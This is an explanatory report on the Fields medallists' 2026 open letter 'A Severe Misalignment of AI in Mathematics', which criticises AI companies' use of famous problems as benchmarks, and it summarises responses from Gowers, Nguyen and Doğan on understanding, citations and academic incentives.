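On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They call AI companies' use of mathematical problems as benchmarks "detrimental to the science of mathematics" and harmful to mathematicians as a community.

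The signatories' main argument is that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and the signatories fear that mass-produced answers could damage the field. They add that companies rush to announce results without properly writing them up or citing earlier work. They also worry about students, who develop their skills by working on problems.

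Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the Fields medallists' letter, compared AI solutions to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who didn't sign, gives an example of what people can learn by working on a problem themselves. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but by taking differences of cubes, then differences of those differences, and so on, he discovered a general pattern in the powers of whole numbers.

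First Proof's results support the signatories' concern about citations. There is less evidence for their prediction of lasting harm to mathematics. The unit distance result shows that an AI solution can enrich a field when mathematicians take the time to study it, and the signatories accept that AI could speed up genuine understanding. They ask companies, mathematicians and society to act urgently, but don't propose specific rules or a ban on such benchmarks.

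Tao's signature drew particular attention. He had co-written the large AlphaEvolve study, helped lead the UCLA team in First Proof and appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao now thinks companies are increasingly racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society.

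Another signatory, Martin Hairer, belongs to AGMAI, the advisory group whose recommendations OpenAI followed only in part for its October release.

In a personal reply included in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen defends AI mathematics. He argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully absorbed, and that formally verified AI proofs will simply add to their tools. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery too. This is a reasonable answer to complaints about proofs nobody fully understands, but it doesn't address missing citations or the training of students.

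M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, makes a different criticism of the letter in the same post. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at what these institutions reward, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for changes in their own profession.
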